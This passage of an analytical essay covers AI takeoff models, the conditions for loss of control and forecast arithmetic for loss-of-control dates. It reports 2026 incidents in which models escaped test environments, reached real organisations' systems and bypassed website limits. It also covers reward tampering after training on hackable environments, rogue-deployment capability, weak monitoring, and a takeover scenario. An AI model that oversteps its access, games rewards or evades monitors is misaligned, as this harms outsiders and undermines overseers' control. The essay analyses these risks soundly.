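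Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at some tasks, but people still slow down the rest. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same number of AI researchers over more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, comparable to *r*, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff at the leading companies, 0.92 ÷ 0.86, and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which gives a return of 3.45.

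The efficiency figure is barely above the threshold. When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of runs. He stresses that this is not a probability. An explosion occurred in 0% of runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and 85% of runs with the fastest fifth, so better data on efficiency growth would help more than better data on everything else. METR's recent measurements of faster-growing time horizons hardly change the result, because they improve the return that was already high. The model leaves out experimental compute, so if experiments are a serious bottleneck, 49% is too high.

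Some of the gains could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be most useful for improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. Suppose two processes each take half of a system's computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The system would still need 50.5% of its original computing power, so it would be slightly less than twice as efficient overall. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other process. AI could also become superhuman at improving algorithms, mathematics and code well before it is superhuman at everything else. Superintelligence requires superhuman ability at virtually all cognitive tasks, so the interval before it arrives would then be much longer than one would expect from the speed of AI research.

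### The time each round takes

In the accelerating case above, doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Nobody expects this to happen literally, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives one reason it couldn't. The standard equation assumes that each improvement immediately speeds up further progress, but a real company has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and proves that capability cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

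In an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI designs computer chips. The first doubling of speed might take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so that speed would become infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, speed would double only five times in those four years, a 32-fold gain. Progress would always take some time, though it could still be faster than exponential if each generation improved by more than the last.

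According to Chan and colleagues, frontier training runs can last three months or more, while the ninth doubling in their example takes two weeks. A company could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, or by shortening the run with more efficient training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

The AI Futures Project ran into the same problem. Until August 2026, its model largely ignored the time needed to retrain an AI with new algorithms. Adding that time made the model's predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

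### What the AI Futures Model gives

The model treats the interval after automated coding as a second phase, driven by research taste. Researchers with better taste make more progress from the same experiments, which partly makes up for a shortage of computing power. Lifland's median guess is that the best human researcher's taste is worth about four times the median researcher's, and the model allows AI to go beyond the human range.

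In February 2026, METR put superintelligence at about mid-2031 on the model's fast timelines. Kokotajlo's median for AC at the time was late 2029, which suggests an interval of about a year and a half. This estimate is rough because METR did not tie the mid-2031 date to Kokotajlo's settings, and the difference between two medians may not equal the median interval.

Halstead and Lifland adjust the model's output for things it leaves out. The most important omission is AI's effect on hardware through automated chip design and production. Including it would shorten the longest takeoffs most, because a slow takeoff gives new hardware time to arrive. Halstead thinks it would make an interval of five years or more between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) quite unlikely. He therefore gives each run a maximum interval, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. An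 eight-year run keeps its length half the time, and otherwise shrinks to five years or two. He also gives each run a 25% chance of a minimum interval of six months, because the model may have missed some research steps. Lifland shortens his intervals too, partly because of hardware and partly because he expects AI to automate the wider economy.

The group's November forecasts leave even less time, with a substantial chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI both arrive in 2027. TED-AI would still have to develop into superintelligence.

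### Evidence from inside the companies

In September, Cunningham and colleagues compared the current strength of the loop with the strength needed for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive by the end of that period. If it had no effect at the start, productivity rose by about 9% per point. The true figure was probably lower, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one input to research.

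But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the last five points, from two to four times its original level, the recent gain would have been about 15% per point, roughly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude did 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. To get these figures, Tadepalli writes, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks it counted.

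Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies less acceleration than it might seem to. Freeing people from 26% of their work lets them do about 1.35 times as much of the rest (1 ÷ 0.74). If labour has a weight of one third, research effort rises by only about 10%. METR's estimate for October is far higher, with AI making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. AI also helps with tasks that people still lead, which could explain part of the gap. It may also improve the choice of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Other skills lag behind, and OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

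Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in late November.

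Both statements could be true. AI's help may have become important only in the autumn, or it may have been important all along but only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The second possibility is the balanced case in the standard equation, where AI does all the research and progress still doesn't accelerate. The October report is stronger evidence about speed because it rests on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much progress had sped up. But the report describes one company before its latest models, and METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that the loop may be stronger elsewhere.

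## From a capable system to an actual loss of control

Faster research inside AI companies would bring powerful systems sooner, but such a system could exist for years without anyone losing control of it. The three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for an active loss (the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it and enough access to do harm) must all hold for the same system at the same time, so the loss can't come before the last of them:

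date of active loss ≥ latest of (capability, propensity, access)

AGI doesn't appear in this formula. The dates below are invented. In every case, AGI arrives in 2032 and loss of control follows as soon as the last condition holds.

| Loss of control comes | Capability | Access | Propensity | Date of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 2029 | 2028 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Soon after AGI | 2032 | 2030 | 2033 | 2033 |
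| Years after AGI | 2033 | 2041 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Never | 2033 | 2034 | Never | Never |

### Capability

Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant capabilities: carrying out long plans autonomously, deception, inferring what people believe, awareness of its own situation, evading oversight, persuasion, and copying and adapting itself. None of these requires an AI to do accounting or manage legal cases, so a system that was excellent at planning and computer security but poor at most office jobs might meet this condition before anyone had built AGI.

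Experts disagree about which combination of these abilities would be enough. Stix and colleagues found that some authors mention superintelligence when they describe loss of control, which by definition rules out a loss before superintelligence exists. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

This condition might also be met later than AGI, because the abilities have to work together, in sequence, over long periods and outside the laboratory, while people try to stop the system. It is not obvious that an AI that matches good professionals could hold out against governments and companies with equally good AI.

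In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control. Researchers had seen rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities in laboratories, but the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Agents lost track of longer tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles.

Part of that verdict is already out of date. It described agents that could reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour. METR's November time horizon of 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to roughly seven hours at 80%, about 13 times the February figure. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and a longer time horizon doesn't show that an AI could resist being shut down.

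METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this more directly by studying agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which are close to the three conditions. It found that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to rise substantially within months. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, so this was a less demanding test than an audit.

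### Propensity

Evidence on propensity grew in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

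The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. The oldest continued its attack. Another raised the possibility that its target was real, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest concluded that its target was real and stopped. This might mean that newer models behave better, though Anthropic cautions against concluding much from three isolated cases.

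Anthropic's interpretation changed over the following weeks. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the models act as people intend). At the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence to fit what it was first told. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint about a letter to Congress in which the company blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, a position it later walked back.

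Testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot explain what the model did there. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In October the company disclosed more cases, some of them from internal use rather than tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) noted that government sites were among those affected. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

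All of this is far from a severe loss of control. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and saw no sign in them of a model pursuing a goal of its own or trying to copy itself elsewhere. But a model without a goal of its own would still meet the propensity condition if it harmed outsiders to complete an assigned task, carried on when it should stop, and had great enough abilities and access.

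Anthropic also tested where such behaviour comes from by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This suggests that the propensity to misbehave depends heavily on the quality of training, which can deteriorate without any gain in capability. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for various faults. A company in a greater hurry might not have stopped, and its models could become dangerously prone to such behaviour well before AGI. Better training, however, could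 keep the propensity rare long after AGI.

### Access

Bengio and colleagues divide access into three parts: how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI can act through, and what permissions it has. The same model poses a very different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that manages cloud computing. People decide what access to give an AI, so the timing depends more on commercial and strategic pressure than on research.

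Companies mostly face pressure to give AI systems access early, because they expect lasting advantages from adopting AI first, and strict permissions slow work down and add expense. AI companies also use their best models internally, so the first system capable enough to be dangerous may already be working on AI research, which Stix and colleagues count as a high-stakes setting. Owners of power grids, by contrast, could wait for years after AGI before giving AI systems access.

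But a system's capability can affect how much access it gets. Stix and colleagues warn that a highly advanced AI might persuade poorly informed users to give it more resources and permissions. Strict limits that work for today's systems could then fail without anyone formally deciding to relax them.

### When only the trigger is missing

Stix and colleagues say the world is in a "state of vulnerability" once AI systems have, or could acquire for themselves, the capability and access needed to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. In the last row of the table above, the world enters this state in 2034 and never leaves it.

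The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error by a system whose aims don't conflict with anyone's. Allowing for malfunctions makes the propensity condition easier to meet. It also means solving alignment wouldn't end the danger, because nobody could guarantee in advance that a powerful system would never malfunction.

Stix and colleagues think society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Whether they are right depends on how the yearly chance of a trigger changes. They give no estimate of that chance, so the rates used here are invented for illustration. At a constant 2% a year, the chance of at least one trigger is 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. If the yearly chance starts at 2% but halves every five years, the total never rises above about 14%. Stix and colleagues recommend limited permissions, testing, monitoring and emergency plans,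 all of which could lower the yearly chance. Their argument for eventual failure therefore depends on the assumption that such measures stop improving, or that growing capability and wider deployment cancel out the improvement.

### Two quiet years in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the one where companies keep racing, a misaligned superintelligence exists by December 2027, life seems basically fine for most people through 2028 and 2029, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In his interview with AXRP, Eli Lifland put the point of no return in late 2027. By the Safety Report's definition, people in the story lose control at about the time superintelligence arrives, so someone who waited for visible harm would date the loss more than two years too late.

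Asked why the takeover takes so long, Lifland said that the AI has little to lose by waiting. The biggest risk is that people take back control, which is extremely unlikely by then because governments and companies rely on the AI for their decisions. Waiting also gives it time to build the robots, factories and power plants for an economy that can run without people. The length of the delay therefore depends on how fast it can build them, and Lifland finds it hard to predict how fast a robot workforce would grow.

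He doesn't defend the exact figure of two years. He said the timing had not been given much thought, and he conceded that it is slightly odd for the AI to be sure that people won't regain control but not yet sure that it could survive without them. He also gives less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, since keeping people alive would take few of its resources. If it let them live, people could lose control permanently without any later catastrophe to mark the date.

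In the other ending, the warning signs are the same, but a committee of company and government officials votes to slow down. The company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, and its AI turns out to be aligned. Lifland admits that the characters could not have been confident of this result. Still, the company never loses control of its AI in this ending, even though the capability forecast is almost the same in both.

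### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control without a misaligned system or a trigger. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, institutions have less reason to take account of people, and votes and consumer choices have less effect. Changes in one area also encourage changes in the others, because economic power influences politics and culture. The result, according to the paper, could be effectively irreversible, even if every step looked reasonable and no AI disobeyed anyone.

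This process could start before AGI, because AI only has to be cheaper or more convenient than people in enough roles. It would probably finish much later, because it requires replacing people throughout society. An active loss, by contrast, might begin at a single company.

Some small-scale evidence supports the first steps. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In another study, clinicians were about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it. People could presumably regain both the habit of checking and the lost skill, and Bengio and colleagues call the idea of society-wide effects highly speculative. The strongest objection to the disempowerment argument is that voters and governments could act while they still have power, by restricting AI in some roles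 or sharing out its income. But any company or country that holds back may lose ground to those that don't.

### Why today's low risk depends on capability forecasts

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted. The first claim in Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims concern the models' alignment and the company's safeguards.

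In October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A year earlier, METR (2025) had also cited limited capabilities as one reason for judging the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 to be low.

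The reason the risk is low matters because some reasons last longer than others. If the risk is low because a company knows how to train trustworthy models, a stronger successor may be just as safe. If it is low because monitoring works, it stays low for as long as the monitors keep up. If it is low because models can't do enough damage, that reassurance lasts only until one can, and predicting when that will happen requires a capability forecast. If the forecast date moves a year earlier, the reassurance also ends a year earlier. Control wouldn't necessarily fail then, but safety would depend on alignment, access limits and monitoring, which METR's reviewers trusted less.

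Such a judgement also goes out of date quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November but covers models as of 15 July. At the recent rate, time horizons would have doubled once between those dates. In this second review, METR also agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

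### The sceptics' case

Bengio and colleagues report two arguments from researchers who consider catastrophic loss of control implausible. Some think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities. The requirements are demanding, and nobody has shown a system that meets them all in the real world. But several of the weaknesses listed in February concerned long tasks, where AI has since improved rapidly. Past failures are better evidence that these abilities will take a long time than that they will never come. AI also still depends on people to run power stations and make chips. That dependence might prevent human extinction for decades, but it wouldn't guarantee control, because switching off an AI that hospitals, banks and armies relied on could be extremely damaging.

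Other sceptics expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, and the incidents of 2026 give them some support. Companies found and disclosed the incidents before anything catastrophic happened, and then improved their defences. Anthropic now runs a monitor during tests that blocks suspicious actions in real time and alerts a person. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million records that found no other case as serious as the four already known.

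The same incidents show how slow detection can be. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed nothing. The fourth incident happened in January but was not discovered until August, because the first search missed it. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its evaluation records, after the fact, and its staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

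The four incidents were also easy to catch, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of them. A more capable system that hid its actions would be harder to catch. Bengio and colleagues note that models now often recognise when they are being tested, so some dangerous abilities may not show up before release. Monitoring will improve, partly because companies can use better AI to do it, but good monitoring at one company doesn't protect against a system that another company runs less carefully.

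## Combining the estimates into loss-of-control dates: a worked example

To forecast when an active loss of control might happen, a forecaster has to combine three estimates: when AI will reach some milestone, how long after that a system capable of takeover will appear, and whether people will then lose control. All three are uncertain, so a probability for each year is more useful than a single date.

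### The formula

Let *M*(*y*) be the chance that the milestone has arrived by year *y*, and *q*(*l*) the chance that a takeover-capable system follows *l* years later. The chance that such a system exists by year *y* is

*C*(*y*) = Σ *q*(*l*) × *M*(*y* − *l*)

where the sum covers every possible lag *l*. With a lag of three years, for example, a takeover-capable system exists by 2035 only if the milestone came by 2032, so that part of the sum uses the milestone forecast for 2032.

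The last step is to multiply by *p*, the chance that people lose control once a takeover-capable system exists:

*L*(*y*) = *p* × *C*(*y*)

All assumptions about the system's propensities, its access and the safeguards around it go into *p*. *L*(*y*) is the chance that a takeover-capable system exists by year *y* and that people lose control at some point, possibly after *y*. An AI might wait for years before acting, as in *AI 2027*, so the chance that people have already lost control by year *y* may be much lower than *L*(*y*), and cannot be higher.

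### Two forecasts and one set of lags

Forecast A is Brendan Halstead's August 2026 forecast for an Automated Coder (AC), published by the AI Futures Project. It gives a 60% chance of an AC by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His group's November forecasts are earlier, so A is no longer at the early extreme. Forecast B is the AGI forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP experts with its condition removed. It gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The calculation uses January of each year.

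The other inputs are illustrative. Both forecasts start at zero in January 2027 and rise in straight lines between the published points. The lag has a 25% chance of being one year, a 50% chance of being three years, and a 25% chance of being ten years. Takeoff models allow all three lags, but no source gives this distribution.

On these assumptions, A rises by 20 percentage points a year until 2030 and by 4 points a year after that. B rises by about 1.7 points a year until 2039. The sum for January 2035 is:

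| Lag | Chance of this lag | Milestone needed by | A: milestone reached | A: lag × milestone | B: milestone reached | B: lag × milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | January 2034 | 76% | 19% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| 3 years | 50% | January 2032 | 68% | 34% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 10 years | 25% | January 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | | | | **53%** | | **7%** |

The ten-year lag adds nothing, because the milestone would have had to arrive by January 2025.

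### When the chance reaches 10%

Repeating the sum for other years gives the date at which the chance of a takeover-capable system passes each level.

| Chance | Under A | Under B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | January 2029 | Spring 2033 | 4 years |
| 10% | January 2030 | Spring 2037 | 7 years |
| 25% | January 2031 | End of 2045 | 15 years |
| 50% | January 2034 | Late 2061 | 28 years |

The median dates for the milestones themselves, mid-2029 for A and mid-2057 for B, are also 28 years apart. But a government that wants to be ready by the time the chance reaches one in ten has only seven more years under B than under A, so the policies the two forecasts call for may be less different than they seem from the medians.

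B's 10% date depends only on the forecast up to spring 2036, so the median has no effect on it. B would still pass 10% in the same month even if the experts moved their median to 2100 or decided that AGI would come by 2039 or never. The early tail of a forecast therefore determines when the risk becomes a practical concern.

A common shortcut is to add the average lag, here 4.25 years, to the milestone date. This gives late 2033 for A's median, close to the correct date of January 2034. But it gives late 2031 for the 10% level, which is almost two years too late, because the first takeover-capable systems come mostly from the cases with short lags.

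Preparation must start early enough to finish by the 10% date. If a safeguard takes three years to develop, work must start by January 2027 under A and by spring 2034 under B. If preparation takes ten years, as negotiating and enforcing an international agreement might, the starting dates are January 2020 and spring 2027. So even someone who accepts the LEAP forecast, and thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2057, has a reason to start a ten-year project in 2027.

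The 10% threshold is also a choice. People often insure against disasters much less likely than that, and a lower threshold would make every starting date earlier.

### Choosing a value for *p*

Nobody has measured *p*, so the best available substitutes are published opinions about how likely AI is to end in catastrophe. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the long-run outcome if machines eventually surpass people at every task. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he claims no precision for the figure.

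Using these as the ends of a range for *p* gives the following chances for January 2035. The middle row uses the median answer to another question in the 2023 survey.

| *p* | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 27% | 3.5% |

The choice of *p* changes the result tenfold, and the choice of forecast changes it about sevenfold. A disagreement about control can therefore cancel out a disagreement about timelines. For example, *L* passes 1% in September 2030 with forecast A and a *p* of 5%, and in December 2030 with forecast B and a *p* of 50%.

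People's views on the two questions tend to go together, though. Reed (2026) interviewed Irving in June and reported that Irving expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years but allowed that it could take 10 to 20, so his 50% fits A much better than B. The researchers who gave 5% mostly expected it to be decades before machines could do every task. Pairing each *p* with the forecast that suits it leaves only the extremes, 27% and 0.4%, which differ by a factor of about 75.

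Most other well-known estimates fall within the range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) listed about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, gave 99.99%, which would make *L* almost equal to *C*. Hinton said that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

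### Why published figures are poor substitutes for *p*

These people were answering different questions, as Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* points out about such figures in general. Some figures count only extinction, while others count any permanent loss of human power. They also cover different periods and rest on different assumptions.

Irving's 50% is for deaths only. People could survive a loss of control, so his *p* for loss of control should be higher, unless he thinks losing control always means dying. His figure also already includes the chance that smarter-than-human AI never arrives, so multiplying it by *C*(*y*) counts that chance twice. A reader can correct for this by dividing the figure by the chance that such AI ever arrives. If Irving put that chance at 90%, a number invented for this example, his 50% would become a *p* of about 56%.

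The survey question closest to *p* asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%. Another group of respondents, asked about AI causing the same outcome in any way, gave a median of 5%. The two medians are inconsistent as a single set of beliefs, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. The first question's wording probably brought a particular danger to mind. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. People who saw examples of the odds of rare events gave much lower estimates.

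The severity of the outcome matters at least as much as the wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median is only 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, even if AI progresses rapidly. A bounded loss of control could easily cause the first level of harm and still fall far short of the second.

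### How the assumptions affect the result

A and B forecast different milestones, but the calculation applies the same lags to both. LEAP's AGI is far more demanding than an AC, so the lag after B's milestone should be shorter. If it were zero, B would give 13% by January 2035 and pass 10% in January 2033, only three years after A does. The lag could even be negative, if a takeover-capable system existed before the panel recognised AGI.

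Unlike B, A also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. A reader who puts a 20% chance on a slowdown that rules out a takeover-capable system before 2035 would lower A's 53% to about 42%.

The straight-line assumption matters most for B, because the earliest point that LEAP published is for 2039. If B instead stays at zero until January 2033 and then rises in a straight line to the same 20% in 2039, the chance of a takeover-capable system by January 2035 falls from 7% to less than 1%, and the 10% date moves two years later, to spring 2039. The published forecast fits both versions. LEAP's panel could settle this by forecasting the early 2030s directly, which would be more useful here than a more precise median.

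The lags may be too short. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of being able to do every task, and 60% within 30 years. If we use those chances as the lags, spread evenly between the stated points, A's figure for January 2035 falls from 53% to about 13%, while the 10% date moves only from January 2030 to spring 2033. The survey's lags are probably too long for this purpose, because a system might be able to take over before it is vastly better than people at everything. But they also start from a much harder milestone than AC, so they leave out the time between AC and that milestone.

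The formula also treats the milestone date and the lag as unrelated, although the same causes probably affect both. If better algorithms are easy to find, AC should arrive early and a much stronger system should follow quickly. Halstead's own forecast allows for this by taking complete simulated histories, each with its own AC date and takeoff length, and reweighting them to match his AC forecast.

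In an extreme case, the overall mix of lags stays the same, but the earliest quarter of possible milestone dates gets the one-year lag, the middle half gets the three-year lag and the latest quarter gets the ten-year lag. A's probability by January 2035 then rises from 53% to 68%. Its 10% date moves from January 2030 to mid-2028, and B's moves from spring 2037 to January 2034. The real link between dates and lags is presumably weaker, but any link of this kind makes early loss-of-control dates more likely.

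Finally, *p* may depend on how much time people have to prepare. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover if strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff, and a 75% risk with almost no dedicated effort. His plans differ in political will as well as in time, so a later date alone would not bring the risk down to 7%; people would also have to use the extra time to prepare.

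LEAP's experts also expect more risk if AI progresses faster. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity is 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 0.08% and 2% if it is slow. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But in the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, so part of the difference comes from a lower chance that a dangerous system exists at all, and that chance belongs in *C* rather than *p*.

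If *p* falls over time, the early years matter even more. Suppose, again only for illustration, that *p* is 40% for a system that arrives before 2035 and 10% for one that arrives later. Under B, the chance of a takeover-capable system is 7% by January 2035 and 32% by January 2050. The chance that such a system arrives by January 2050 and escapes control is then 0.4 × 7% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 5%, and more than half of that comes from the 7% chance that the system arrives before 2035.

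## What could stop or slow the scaling of AI

Forecasts of AGI within a few years mostly assume that AI companies can keep scaling, which means training and running AI with ever more computing power, data and money. Scaling could falter in three ways. The inputs could stop growing because companies cannot get enough electricity, chips, text or credit. The inputs could keep growing but produce smaller and smaller improvements. Or AGI could require an ability that today's methods lack and that more computing power would not provide.

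Outside observers would see different signs of each problem. A shortage of inputs would show up in chip and electricity figures before it affected test scores. If returns were falling, scores would flatten while spending kept rising. A missing ability could stay hidden the longest, because scores would keep rising on every test that didn't require it.

### Power, chips, data and money

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It measured their size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform. GPT-4 had probably taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On trend, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹, or 10,000 times as many. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each possible limit would allow:

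| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the delay while signals pass through the model and back at each training step, and extra chips cannot shorten it. Every range reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so Epoch AI concluded that a training run of that size was probably feasible. It expected power to run short first, then chip-making capacity. Shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were already limiting chip production.

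The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that drew 27 megawatts of power. The projected run for 2030 uses 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Dividing 5,000 by 4 × 2 × 3 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 megawatts is between 5 and 6 gigawatts. The largest power station in the United States, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts.

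PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a later, higher projection that Epoch AI made in April 2025. Under that projection, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* puts the capacity of all American AI data centres at about 5 gigawatts, so this supercomputer alone would need nearly twice that. Builders have kept pace so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of current measurements, shows that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

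Chips may run short sooner than the 2024 study implied. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Companies can grow their computing faster than the supply only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their use grew 3.5-fold a year from a 25% share, they would need half of the world's supply in 2027 and all of it in 2029. Their growth would have to slow towards the growth rate of chip production before then.

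Customers compete for the same chips, and in May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Some relief has come from supply, as capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom ships doubled in one quarter.

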